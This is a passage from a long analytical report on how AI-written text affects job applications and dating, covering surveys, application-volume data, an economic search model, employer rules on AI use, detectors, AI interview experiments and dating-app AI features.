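Applicants now also face some pressure to hide any sign of AI. In Greenhouse's 2026 survey, 51% of the 302 Australian respondents had rewritten an application so that it would not look AI-generated. Since 84% of the Australians used AI in their job search, at least 35% must have done both. The others who rewrote an application could include people who had written everything themselves and worried that nobody would believe it.

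*Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, November 2026) reported that Gen Z job seekers, among others, were rewriting their CVs because they worried about sounding like AI. IT之家's *AI简历泛滥之下，Z世代求职者开始担心自己“看起来像AI”过不了初筛* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, attributes the finding to a Greenhouse survey of more than 1,100 job seekers in Britain and Ireland. They appear to be part of the same sample, so Cawley's report is probably not independent evidence.

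Their worry has some basis. According to CV Genius, a company that sells CV tools, 56% of hiring managers consider an obviously AI-written CV a significant negative or a dealbreaker. A third said they always or often see CVs that appear to be entirely AI-written, and 27% said the same of cover letters that still contain part of the applicant's prompt. A leftover prompt is easy to recognize, but the recruiters in *Labor market signals* did no better than chance at identifying which letters ChatGPT had helped write, so managers may often be wrong about less obvious cases.

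*Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 89% of employers in Britain and Ireland believe they have turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated. This figure, also from Greenhouse, is the share of employers who think this has happened at least once, not the share of candidates they lost.

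An applicant can't always tell that a letter will look AI-written, because one that seems good on its own may repeat passages in other applicants' letters. Hyde described a customer in Melbourne who had shortlisted 12 people for a chief marketing officer job. Six of them had sent cover letters, and all six letters shared at least one identical paragraph.

The fear of sounding like AI doesn't necessarily make people use it less. FM Business Daily (2026) reproduces a chatbot prompt, suggested by CV-Library, for rewriting a CV so that it "sounds like a real person, not a template". Applicants who follow this advice use AI twice, first to write the text and then to disguise it. If enough of them use the same prompt, recruiters may learn to recognize the rewritten text as well.

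The fear is harder to address for people who write without AI. If Ruth's natural style is smooth and well organized, she may start leaving in a clumsy sentence or cutting a good one to avoid suspicion. Her rivals' use of AI would then make her proposals worse, even though she had never used a chatbot.

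## Application volumes and crowded job openings

Application counts come mostly from the software that receives applications, since few job seekers keep count. Hiring is congested when employers receive more applications than they can assess properly. Most of the figures people cite as proof that AI has caused congestion come from companies that sell hiring software or run job sites. These figures measure different things, and none shows how many applications AI wrote.

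### What the counts measure

*AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that applications on LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year. Fortune, citing the Times, puts the average in June 2025 at 11,000 applications a minute. That October, a LinkedIn representative gave the same growth rate but nearly 9,500 applications a minute, according to *Recruiters are 'drinking through a fire hose' of job applications, experts say* (Caldwell, 2025). These site-wide totals also rise when LinkedIn has more members or more jobs, so its figures per opening are more useful. In January 2026, LinkedIn said that applicants per open role in the United States had doubled since spring 2022, according to HR Dive.

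Greenhouse's figures are harder to reconcile. *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters* (2026) reports that the average candidate sends 239% more applications than when ChatGPT came out. The podcast page for Chain of Thought's *The AI Hiring Doom Loop* says that applications generally rose by 239%. *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring* (Bagga and Mann, 2026) cites a Greenhouse figure that applications per posting about doubled over the same period. If each candidate sent 3.4 times as many applications and each posting received only twice as many, the number of candidates per posting must have fallen by about 40%. That would be odd in a weak job market, so the 239% may not describe the average candidate.

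Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) covers 161.8 million applications to 9,473 companies in the United States from January to August 2026. Of every 1,000 applications, 32 led to a first interview and 5 to a hire. The number of applications stayed flat over those months, but applications per hire fell from 249 to 199 because companies hired 27.7% more people. Applications per hire can therefore rise or fall without any change in what applicants do.

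Axios (2026) reports that recruiters on Ashby, a hiring platform, process about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. Some of that rise could reflect fewer hires. Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here* reports that hiring was still 30% below its 2021 level. It also reports that each recruiter handled 93% more applications and 40% more open roles than in 2021, which works out to only about 38% more applications per role.

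Applications are also spread unevenly across jobs, which averages don't show. Metaview, which sells software for screening applications, analyzed public records of 128 million applications to about 784,000 jobs.

| Year the job opened | Mean applications | Median applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 59.5 | 5 |
| 2023 | 119.5 | 9 |
| 2024 | 150.8 | 14 |
| 2025 | 181.2 | 26 |
| 2026 (part of the year) | 180.6 | 45 |

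Half of the jobs opened in 2026 had drawn 45 applications or fewer, but a minority drew enough to raise the mean to 181. The median has grown ninefold since 2022, so ordinary openings have become more crowded too. Metaview warns that the mix of employers in the data changed from year to year, which could explain some of the growth.

Royle (2026) reports in *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* that Chait says most applicants apply to the same famous companies. That can't be the whole explanation, because Greenhouse's smallest customers receive 474 applications per hire and its largest receive only 171.

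### How much of the rise is due to AI

LinkedIn's doubling is measured from spring 2022, which was several months before ChatGPT's release and a good time to look for work. Shibu (2026) reports in *Job-Seekers Find the Market ‘Challenging to Break Through’* that US job openings had fallen to their second-lowest level in five years by January 2026. LinkedIn's data also show global hiring about 20% below its pre-pandemic level. Garduño (2026), in *LinkedIn Data Outlines How AI is Reshaping Work*, attributes the hiring decline mainly to the economy and monetary policy rather than AI.

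A weak job market can crowd openings even if nobody changes how they apply. If the number of openings falls by a third while the same people send the same number of applications, each opening gets 50% more applications. If each person also sends a third more, applications per opening double. People may well send more when jobs are scarce, with or without a chatbot. Burleigh (2024) quotes an observer who saw technology workers applying for jobs in education and finance workers applying to technology companies.

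Applying had also become easier before chatbots could write applications. One-click buttons spare applicants from filling in forms, and remote jobs are open to people who live far away. Katie Tanner, a human resources consultant in Utah, told the Times that a fully remote job she advertised on LinkedIn drew 400 applications in 12 hours and more than 1,200 within days. AI may have written many of these applications, but a remote technology job requiring three years' experience would probably have been popular anyway.

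Ashby's earlier records suggest that much of the growth in applications came early. In Ashby's *2023 Trends Report*, updated in February 2024, Codell (2023) found that weekly applications per opening tripled for business jobs and grew 2.6-fold for technical jobs between January 2021 and January 2024. ChatGPT was available for only the last 14 of those 36 months, and tools that apply to jobs automatically were less common than they are now.

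The number of applications per person was rising decades before AI ghostwriting. In surveys that Bagga and Mann compiled, about 70% of unemployed people who applied for jobs in 1979–80 sent one to three applications a month, and almost none sent more than ten. By 2021–22, nearly 20% sent 20 or more. AI has probably added to this growth by removing the work of tailoring each application, but nobody has measured how much.

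### The feedback loop

Chait calls the current situation an "AI doom loop". Applicants use AI to send more applications, so recruiters have less time for each one. Fewer applicants get replies, and those who hear nothing send even more.

There is reasonable evidence that people are applying for more jobs. In a 2025 Greenhouse survey, nearly half of job seekers said they were submitting more applications that year, Fortune reports. AI is a likely reason. Neil Webster, who runs the software company Employment Hero in New Zealand, says in *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market* (Edmunds, 2026) that someone who used to apply for four or five jobs at a time can apply for 20 or 30 with AI. But New Zealand also had its highest unemployment since 2015, so AI wasn't the only reason to apply more widely.

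The claim that each application gets less attention is partly an inference, because no published count shows how long recruiters spend on each one. Gem's data show that recruiters handle more applications, and if their hours had stayed the same, each application would get about half as much time. However, a source quoted by Fortune (2026) says that hiring teams now spend more time reviewing applications, and software does some of the reading.

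Constantz (2025) reports in *LinkedIn to tell job seekers how likely they are to get a response* that more than 14 million applications on one hiring platform got no response in a single quarter of 2024. If applications increase and employers hold the same number of interviews, a smaller share of applicants will get one, however carefully recruiters read.

The claim that silence makes people apply more has the least support. Chait believes it, and it is plausible for somebody who needs a job, but repeated silence could also lead people to give up. The Greenhouse survey shows that many people were sending more applications, but it doesn't show that a lack of replies was the reason. A job site could test this by sending prompt rejections to a random half of unsuccessful applicants and comparing how many applications each half sent afterward.

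The loop also doesn't seem to be speeding up everywhere. Applications on Greenhouse were flat for the first eight months of 2026, even though AI tools were improving and most applicants still weren't getting interviews.

### Why easier applying can lead to fewer hires

Bagga and Mann argue that easier applications were already making the American job market work less well before AI. The average unemployed person had been looking for work for 3.2 months in the 1990s and 5.3 months in the late 2010s. Employers filled a vacancy in two or three weeks in the 1970s and 1980s, but now take more than a month. For a given number of job seekers and vacancies, the market produces about half as many hires as it did in 1975. Specialists who recruit and screen candidates made up 4% of business and financial staff in 1998 and nearly 9% in 2024.

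Their explanation is a search model, in which workers and employers meet at random and decide whether to match. Some workers are permanently more productive than others, but employers can't see which. When someone applies, the employer can hire them unchecked, pay to check them, or keep the vacancy open for somebody better. If applying becomes easier, the next applicant arrives sooner, so employers are more willing to turn down people they haven't checked. Less productive workers then stay unemployed for longer and make up more of the applicants, which gives employers another reason to be choosy.

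Bagga and Mann fitted the model mostly to data from the late 1990s, then lowered the cost of applying until the average job seeker sent 13 applications a month instead of 6.8. (The lower figure is from 1979–80, because they had no direct measure for the 1990s.) Unemployment spells in the model lengthened by 73%, compared with 71% in reality, and the rate at which employers filled vacancies fell by 22%, compared with 20%. They hadn't fitted the model to these changes, so the match is some evidence for it. The trends were stronger in industries that advertised more of their jobs online, though other changes in those industries could have contributed.

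In the model, less productive workers sent twice as many applications as before but found jobs 38% more slowly. More productive workers found jobs as quickly as before, but they too had to send about twice as many applications.

### Adding AI to the model

AI has two effects in the model. It makes applying easier, by enough to double the number of applications per position. It also makes employers' checks 6.5% less accurate, a figure Bagga and Mann derived from Cowgill and colleagues' experiments.

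These changes work against each other. When checks are less reliable, employers gain less by waiting for someone who passes one, so they become more willing to hire people without checking them, which helps less productive workers.

| Outcome | Cheaper applying | Poorer signal | Both | Actual change, late 2010s to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which people find jobs | −10.6% | +5.6% | −5.6% | −12.3% |
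| Average time unemployed | +31.9% | −12.7% | +15.2% | +5.1% |
| Rate at which vacancies fill | −1.9% | +0.1% | −1.8% | −8.3% |
| Hires for a given number of job seekers and vacancies | −8.1% | +3.9% | −4.5% | −3.6% |

Bagga and Mann conclude that less informative applications offset roughly half of the effect of easier applying. That is about right for finding jobs, but less informative applications make almost no difference to how quickly vacancies fill. Together, the two changes continue the trends that online job search began, but more mildly.

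The model is calibrated, meaning its authors chose its numbers to fit selected data, and the result for AI depends heavily on two of those choices. One is the assumption that AI caused all of the doubling in applications that Greenhouse reported. By a rough calculation from their formula, if AI had raised applications by only 50% and the weak job market had caused the rest of the increase, the poorer signal would cancel most of the effect of easier applying.

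The other is the loss of accuracy, which comes from one set of experiments with the 2023 version of ChatGPT. In those experiments, readers' uncertainty rose by about 4%, but Bagga and Mann used rounded figures that imply a rise of about 6%. At 4%, the poorer signal would offset only a little over a third of the effect. Bagga and Mann also treat readers' confidence as accuracy, although many of those readers were confident and wrong. They leave out employers' use of AI to check applicants more cheaply, which in their model would make employers even choosier.

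Recent evidence on how long jobs take to fill is mixed. Axios reports that they take almost 25% longer to fill than before the pandemic, which fits the model. But HR Dive reports that among customers of Employ, another hiring-software company, applications per job rose from 207 in 2024 to 258 in 2025 while the time to fill a job fell from 67.7 days to 63.5.

### Sending more when letters no longer matter

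The pressure to send more applications can continue even if employers learn nothing from the letters. Suppose 100 equally good job seekers compete for 20 interviews a month, each worth 100 to the person who gets it, and employers pick applications at random. If an application takes time and effort worth 2, sending another is worthwhile as long as its chance of getting an interview is above 2%. The job seekers therefore stop at about 1,000 applications in total, or 10 each.

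A chatbot then cuts the effort per application to 0.50 units. The applicants now send about 4,000 applications, or 40 each, and each application has a 0.5% chance of leading to an interview. They still share 20 interviews, and each of them still puts 20 units of effort a month into applying.

Someone who kept writing 10 applications by hand would also spend 20, but would get interviews worth only 5 on average. Each handwritten application would return less than was spent on it, so that person would do better to use a chatbot or stop applying. This is compelled adoption, even though no employer in the example prefers AI-written letters or even reads letters.

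Real job seekers differ in ability and eventually run out of suitable openings, so the pressure is probably weaker than this. It is likely strongest for people with general skills who can work remotely, because they have the most jobs to apply for.

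## How employers and job sites have changed selection

The easiest way for an employer to respond to AI ghostwriting is to ask applicants not to use it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried this with its own applicants. *AI company Anthropic's ironic warning to job candidates* (Burleigh, 2025) described the request in February 2025, and 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications* reports that applicants for both marketing and engineering jobs had to agree to it. In May, applicants still had to answer yes or no to the AI policy and then explain in 200 to 400 words why they wanted to work there. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic wanted to "evaluate your non-AI-assisted communication skills".

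An applicant could agree to the policy and have Claude write the answer anyway. "Why Anthropic?" is also a question about the applicant's interest in the company, which an employer can't check against a test score.

Anthropic dropped the ban in July 2025, as Burleigh (2025) reported in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*. Under Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), candidates should draft their résumé and answers themselves and may then use AI to refine them. They may not use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic says they can.

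The new rule is no easier to enforce for written applications. Anthropic sees only the final text, and a draft that Claude polished can look the same as one it wrote from a prompt. But the rule puts honest applicants at less of a disadvantage. Under the ban, an engineer with clumsy English who obeyed it had to compete without help against people who ignored it. Now she can get help with her English, and obeying the rule only means spending more time writing the draft herself.

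British public employers set nearly the same limits. The Civil Service's *A candidate’s guide to artificial intelligence (AI) in recruitment* allows applicants to use AI to structure their examples and check their grammar, but not to invent experience or produce generic answers to paste in. Applicants must confirm that their information is true, and the Civil Service may reject anyone who uses AI inappropriately. Under the Scottish Government's *Recruitment* guide, applicants who present AI text as their own are committing plagiarism. The government withdraws their applications, and those who already work there may face disciplinary action.

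The Judicial Appointments Commission, which selects judges for England and Wales, threatens heavier penalties. Its *Using artificial intelligence (AI)* allows candidates to use AI to improve examples they have written, but those who break the rules risk disqualification from the current and future competitions and referral to their professional regulator. A lawyer who cheats therefore puts her present career at risk. If she would lose 20 times as much from being caught as she could gain by cheating, a 5% chance of being caught is enough to deter her. The same chance would hardly deter a graduate who is applying for forty jobs and would lose only one of them if caught.

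The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, told them in June 2025 to add four short essay questions to most job advertisements. Applicants who answer must certify that they used their own words and did not use "a consultant or artificial intelligence". Unusually, the rule also covers paid human ghostwriters. But the questions are optional, nobody scores the answers, and agencies can't reject an applicant for skipping them, as OPM (2026) repeated. Hiring managers read the answers much as they would a cover letter, so applicants have some reason to get help polishing them, and the certification is the only safeguard against it.

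One of the four questions has since changed for reasons unrelated to AI. Critics called the question, which was about executive orders, a loyalty test. A judge blocked it, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*, and OPM replaced it two weeks later. OPM has also made it easier for agencies to use AI themselves. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes guidance that AI tools that help evaluate applicants probably don't need the stricter risk controls required for some government AI.

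Some employers don't try to control who does the writing. The University of Plymouth's *Candidate application guidance* welcomes AI help with formatting, structure and wording, and tells candidates that recruiters will look for clear, specific examples. Honest applicants then lose nothing by obeying the rule, but they may still need AI to keep up with everyone else. Specific examples are weaker evidence than they used to be, because a chatbot can easily invent them. NHS Employers' *Guidance on the use of artificial intelligence in candidate applications* (2025) describes candidates who put application questions into a chatbot and copy out the answers. Interviewers therefore have to find out whether the events in an applicant's examples happened.

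Rules on AI use take employers almost no effort to make, and most of the burden falls on applicants who obey them while others don't. A clear rule may end AI polishing where applicants do it only by convention. But where polished text still wins interviews, an unenforced ban gives an advantage to the people who break it.

### Detectors and false accusations

An employer could try to enforce a rule with software that detects AI-written text. Such software typically scores each letter on patterns that are more common in AI text than in human text, such as predictable word choices. The employer chooses the score above which a letter counts as AI-written. Lowering that threshold catches more AI text but also flags more people who wrote their own letters.

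Cover letters are a difficult case because people write them to a formula too. Someone writing in a second language may also stick to common words and safe phrases, which makes the text more predictable.

How often an accusation is wrong depends on how many applicants use AI. This is true of a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of AI-written letters and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and the same pattern holds at other error rates.

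| AI-written letters per 1,000 | AI-written letters flagged | Human letters flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 600 | 480 | 20 | 4% |

As AI use spreads, a larger share of the detector's accusations are correct, so an employer may come to trust it more. But Ruth's risk of a false accusation is still 5% for each letter. If the errors are random, she can expect about two false accusations in forty applications. If they happen because her natural style resembles a chatbot's, the detector may flag her nearly every time, and she may never learn why employers don't reply.

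Even when a detector correctly flags a chatbot's phrasing, the applicant may not have broken a rule. Anthropic and the Civil Service both allow polishing with AI, and the result doesn't show who wrote the first draft. Applicants who want to hide their use of AI can also run a letter through a detector and revise it until it passes. Ruth has nothing to hide, so she has less reason to think of doing this. Detection therefore adds to the pressure to look human but does little to reduce the pressure to use AI.

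Employers do seem to think they have made mistakes. According to the headline of Cawley's *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (2026), 90% of recruiters admitted they had "turned away real candidates they thought were AI". The figure comes from a Greenhouse survey published in November 2026. *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) describes the sample as 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Germany and Australia. For the British and Irish result described earlier, Kitson reports only that employers "believe" they did this.

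These descriptions could cover several kinds of mistake. A "real candidate" could be someone who wrote every word, or a real person who relied heavily on a chatbot. Rejecting the second may be a bad decision, but it isn't a false accusation of using AI. Employers also rarely learn more about the people they reject, so many of these answers must be guesses. Nor does the survey measure the accuracy of detection software, since some employers may have judged by eye. Recruiters who did that in the earlier experiment were no more accurate than chance.

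Greenhouse also sells a remedy. Its chief executive, Chait, told Kitson that the fix was to offer every applicant an interview with a voice AI.

### Watching candidates work

Many employers have responded by adding human interviews. In the British and Irish part of the survey, 90% had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications, and 49% of those employers had added another human interview. Across all five countries, more than half had added one. In an earlier Greenhouse survey from 2025, 39% of US hiring managers were holding more in-person interviews to check that candidates were genuine, according to HRTechEdge.

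An extra interview can only check people whose applications have already succeeded. Chait says five applications in a hundred lead to an interview. If letters have become a worse way to choose those five, a second interview helps the employer pick the best of a weaker group, but it doesn't help a good candidate among the other 95. To help that candidate, the employer would have to talk to more applicants or talk to them sooner. Of the British and Irish employers, 48% would consider an earlier conversation, but even their shortlisted candidates wait an average of 19 days for a first interview.

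Candidates can use AI in video interviews too. HR Dive reports from the 2025 survey that 32% of US hiring managers had caught or suspected candidates using AI scripts in interviews, and 18% reported dealing with deepfakes, in which software changes a person's face or voice. Fortune reports that 65% of managers had caught deceptive AI use, but that figure includes hidden instructions in résumés. Some of the suspected candidates may only have prepared well. Still, an applicant who believes that rivals are reading smooth answers from a second screen faces much the same pressure in the interview as Ruth did with her letter.

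Interviewing in person removes most of the pressure to use AI, because it is hard to consult a chatbot unnoticed. But candidates have to travel and take time off work, which is hardest for people who live far away, care for children or have a disability that makes travel difficult. Anthropic asks candidates who need accommodations for an interview to tell the recruiter early. That may be the only practical arrangement, but it can mean revealing a disability before the employer has made any decision.

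A supervised task shows ability more directly. The shop owner could watch Ruth spend half an hour repairing a broken checkout page and learn more than he would from any letter. But testing all twelve bidders would take six hours of his time and six hours of theirs combined, for a job worth a few hundred dollars. He would probably test two or three, and he would have to choose them by their letters and ratings.

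Take-home tests need less of the employer's time, but a chatbot can often complete them. The Civil Service's *Guidance on the use of Generative AI (Gen AI)* for its Fast Stream scheme allows candidates to practice with AI but not to use it in the tests. This rule is as hard to enforce for tests taken at home as a ban on AI in letters.

An employer can avoid the enforcement problem by allowing AI in the test. Anthropic's guidance gives the example of a coding challenge in which candidates may use Claude. Candidates then gain nothing by using AI secretly, and the employer sees how they work with a tool they will have in the job. They are still under pressure to use AI, since refusing would put them at a disadvantage, but they don't have to hide it.

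Such a test is informative only if the chatbot can't complete it alone. Otherwise everyone submits roughly the same work, as in the pooling outcome. The employer therefore has to set harder problems as the tools improve, and candidates may have to spend longer on them. Candidates with a better subscription would also have an advantage unless the employer gave everyone the same tool.

References are hard to fake because, even if AI wrote them, a former manager vouches for them and an employer can phone her. Relying on references disadvantages people without a suitable referee, who feel more pressure to know the right people than to use AI. They include school leavers, people returning to work after years as carers, and migrants whose former managers are hard to reach.

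### Interviews conducted by AI

An AI interviewer can talk to far more applicants than a recruiting team can. Two large experiments have tested AI interviewing. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits for other companies. Their data cover 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines.

Applicants who passed an initial screening were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI, and it followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Everyone then took a test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

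| Result | Change with AI interviewer |
|---|---|
| Received a job offer | +12% (from 8.70% to 9.73%) |
| Started the job | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | +17% |

The recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. The last two results are shares of everyone assigned to each kind of interview, so they partly reflect the first, because people can't start a job without an offer. Among those who accepted an offer, applicants interviewed by AI were only 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to stay a month. Most of the gain therefore came from recruiters making more offers. The additional hires don't seem to have been worse, at least in their first month.

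Jabarian and Henkel attribute the extra offers partly to better information. The AI covered more topics on average, and 42% of its interviews met their standard for being comprehensive, compared with 39% of the human ones. But recruiters reviewed human-led interviews only if they had conducted them themselves, so some of the difference in offers may come from judging a recording of a stranger rather than someone they had just interviewed. After AI interviews, recruiters gave fewer low scores and more middling ones, but no more high ones. They also relied less on the interview and more on the language test when deciding on offers.

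Applicants for these jobs also competed with each other less than most applicants do. Recruiters judged each one against a fixed standard, so they could make 12% more offers without turning anyone else away. The experiment doesn't show whether an AI interview would help an employer with one vacancy choose a better candidate. It also compared two kinds of interviewer, so it can't show how much either kind learns about applicants that a letter would have hidden.

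Applicants were about as satisfied with the AI as with people, although they found it less natural. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30%. However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

When applicants could choose between talking to an AI and talking to a recruiter, 78% chose the AI. Their test scores were lower on average than those of applicants who chose a recruiter. If employers learned this, they might treat choosing the AI as a sign of a weaker applicant. Applicants who prefer the AI might then ask for a human to avoid giving that impression.

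The other experiment is more relevant to the problem of unreliable applications. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) studied about 37,000 people who applied through LinkedIn for a job as a junior software developer. They randomly assigned 30% to ordinary selection, in which software scored each résumé on keywords and recruiters then chose among the applicants. They assigned the other 70% to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview with a short coding task, and recruiters used the AI's reports to choose among them. Each route sent 35 people to a final interview with a person who didn't know which route they had taken.

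In the final interview, 54% of the candidates from the AI route passed (19 people), compared with 34% of the others (12 people). The difference is 20 percentage points, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 40 points. Two of the four researchers work for micro1, which makes the interview software.

In a larger and more convincing comparison, 23% of candidates who had passed the AI interview had found a new job five months later, according to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 18% of those with top résumé scores. Résumé scores were a crude guide by then, as 1,400 candidates had the maximum. The AI interview also suggested that some candidates had exaggerated their skills. Among 720 candidates whose claims the researchers checked, 21% said they were proficient in at least one required technology that the AI rated them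 as not familiar with, though the AI's ratings may sometimes be wrong.

Only 24% of the people invited to the AI interview completed it. Those who didn't were slightly older and more experienced, but had similar résumé scores. The people who completed it may have been keener, and keen people probably find jobs sooner whatever their ability. The interview helps employers judge interest because spending half an hour on it takes some of the effort that writing a tailored letter used to require.

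Applicants put in nearly all of the time these interviews take. The 5,560 people who completed the interview spent roughly 3,000 hours on it, competing for 35 places in the next round, while software did most of the employer's work. If every employer used such interviews, someone applying for 40 jobs a month would spend more than 20 hours a month on them. That might persuade people to apply for fewer jobs or to use AI to help with their answers.

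Aka and colleagues' interview had some protection against cheating. The software estimated how likely it was that each candidate had not cheated, and candidates needed a score of at least 70%. Recruiters then removed anyone who had left the camera off or was seen using other tabs or devices. These checks might wrongly flag a candidate who looks away to think or who uses assistive software because of a disability. Voice models have improved since these experiments, which helps both AI interviewers and the assistants that candidates use secretly.

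Job seekers have mixed reactions to AI interviews. Fortune (2026) reports a Greenhouse survey in which about four in ten had left a hiring process that required one. Of those who completed one, 51% had heard nothing back, though there was no comparison with human interviews. In Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, 46% wanted the option to ask for a human interviewer. Yet only 8% of British and Irish job seekers told Greenhouse they would refuse an AI interview outright, perhaps because people who need a job will put up with a lot.

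AI interviews are spreading anyway. In the November survey, 41% of employers in Britain and Ireland already used them. The US government requires applicants to certify that AI didn't write their essays. Yet in September it was preparing to test AI interviews on candidates for Tech Force, which recruits private-sector technology experts into two-year government posts, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* (2026).

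### Limits on applications and scarce signals

A job site could instead limit how many applications each person sends, since it can easily count applications even though it can't tell who wrote them. In the earlier example, 100 equally good job seekers competed for 20 interviews, each worth 100. With a chatbot, each application took 0.50 in effort, so each person sent 40 and put in as much effort as their chance of an interview was worth.

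Suppose the site now allows each job seeker 10 applications. They share the same 20 interviews, so each still has a chance worth 20 but puts in effort worth only 5. The limit keeps them from using the effort the chatbot saves on more applications, and employers have a quarter as many to read.

A fee would also reduce the number of applications, but with a different result for applicants. If the site charged 1.50 for each application, on top of effort worth 0.50, job seekers would again stop at about 10. Each would put in effort worth 5 and pay 15 in fees, which together equal the whole value of their chances. The site would keep the fees, and in practice people without a job would find it hardest to pay. Freelancer.com combines a limit with a fee by selling larger monthly allowances of bids to people on more expensive plans.

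A limit is also unfair to some applicants, which the example doesn't show because it assumes everyone has the same chances. Someone whose applications succeed half as often, because of inexperience or employers' prejudice, needs to send twice as many to get the same number of interviews. Applicants can also get around the limit by using a second site, applying directly to employers or opening another account. A site that acted alone might lose customers to one without a limit.

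A site could limit how often people can say that they especially want a job, instead of limiting applications. The roses in the South Korean dating experiment worked this way. Suppose 100 people each apply to 40 of the same 50 openings, so that each opening gets 80 applications, and each person can mark one application as their first choice. Each opening then has two marked applications on average, which even a busy employer can read properly, and applicants can't get more marks by using a chatbot to write their letters.

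Marking a job requires no money or travel, and people without contacts can do it as easily as anyone else. AI could still affect which job they mark. A chatbot might advise Ruth to mark the job where a mark is most likely to win her an interview, even if she would prefer a different one. Her mark would then reflect her strategy as well as her interest, though she would still be giving up the chance to mark another job.

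Marks would also be unevenly spread. A famous company might get hundreds, which would leave it with almost the same problem as before. A small firm that assumes good candidates see it only as a backup would learn much more from a single mark. But once employers rely on marks, they may stop reading unmarked applications, and an applicant would have one serious chance at a time. Using AI to send another 39 applications would then be nearly pointless, so applicants would feel less pressure to do it, but a poorly chosen mark would hurt them more.

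## AI writing features and rules on dating apps

Unlike an employer, which reads its own applications and can change how it selects people, a dating app only carries messages between its users. But it sets rules for them and now offers help with the writing. That help ranges from coaching users on what to improve, to suggesting what they might say, to writing the words for them, to acting for them, for example by choosing whom they meet.

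### From coaching to acting

Hinge's tools are closer to coaching than to ghostwriting. Hinge (2025) launched its first AI coaching feature, Prompt Feedback, in January 2025. It reviews users' profile answers, many of which are a single word, and may suggest a more vivid detail or a small change of tone. Kwok and Vanderbilt (2025) say in *How Prompt Feedback Helps You Get Unstuck While Keeping Your Voice* that it never rewrites an answer. They concede that early prototypes may have softened jokes or prompted users for more when they meant to be understated. Hinge now withholds some feedback on humor and cultural references to keep users from sounding alike.

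In December 2025, Hinge added Convo Starters, which goes further by showing three tips for a first message when a user taps to like a photo or an answer (Hinge, 2025). One example is to debate playing sports versus watching them. The tool won't draft or send a message, according to Hinge's *What are Convo Starters*, so the user still has to write it.

With this tool, Dan wouldn't have to think of a subject, but he would have to write the message himself. A man writing to fifty women would still have to write fifty messages. The tips therefore preserve more of the signal than Freelancer.com's tool, which wrote the whole text. But a message about a woman's love of football is now weaker evidence that Dan studied her profile, because the software may have suggested the topic.

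Tinder's newer tools mostly concern photos and matching. With the user's permission, Photo Insights scans the pictures on their phone, suggests some for the profile and writes a short description of their "vibe", according to Global Dating Insights' *Tinder’s New AI Features Scan Camera Rolls for “Vibe” Insights*. Chemistry suggests people who fit the user's interests. Learning Mode adjusts which profiles users see as they use the app, according to IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout*.

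Bumble offers American users advice on their photos, such as using fewer in which they wear sunglasses. Its AI assistant, Bee, privately asks users about their values, goals and way of communicating, then picks two people and sends both a summary of why they suit each other. The two people handle the conversation and the date themselves, according to The Next Web (2026). Bumble was still testing Bee internally in March 2026. By May, it was also planning for Bee to help people create and improve their profiles, according to Axios' *Bumble plans a reset to lure Gen Z back* (2026).

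Facebook Dating has a chat assistant that helps users with their profiles, suggests ideas for dates, and finds matches from typed requests such as "Find me a Brooklyn girl in tech", according to Meta's *Facebook Dating Adds Features to Address Swipe Fatigue* (2025). Social Media Today raised the concern that the assistant could help people present an invented personality, though Meta doesn't intend it for that.

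| Tool | What the software supplies | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge Prompt Feedback | Comments on a profile answer | Coaching |
| Bumble AI Photo Feedback | Advice on choosing photos | Coaching |
| Hinge Convo Starters | Topics for a first message | Suggesting |
| Tinder Chemistry | People who share the user's interests | Suggesting |
| Facebook Dating assistant | Matches, date ideas and profile help | Suggesting |
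| Tinder Photo Insights | Photos and a short description | Suggesting, with a little writing |
| Bumble Bee | A match and a summary of the reasons for it | Writing and acting |
| Facebook Meet Cute | A weekly match | Acting |

As the companies describe them, none of these tools writes one user's messages to another. But on Volar, the app that closed in 2024, AI stand-ins held the first conversation for both people. Whitney Wolfe Herd, Bumble's founder, has imagined AI "concierges" that would date each other to identify compatible users.

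New companies fail for many reasons, so Volar's closure doesn't show that daters rejected AI stand-ins. But a chat between two stand-ins takes none of the daters' time, so it can't show that either person is interested. It might show whether they are compatible, provided both trained their stand-ins honestly. Someone who mainly wants a first date has a reason to make their stand-in more charming than they are.

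### Outside tools and screenshots

Daters who want finished messages can get them from outside tools such as Rizz. Dan would upload a screenshot of his chat, then paste or retype the suggested reply he liked best. General chatbots can do the same, and The Next Web describes singles asking ChatGPT and Claude to write replies and analyze conversations that went wrong.

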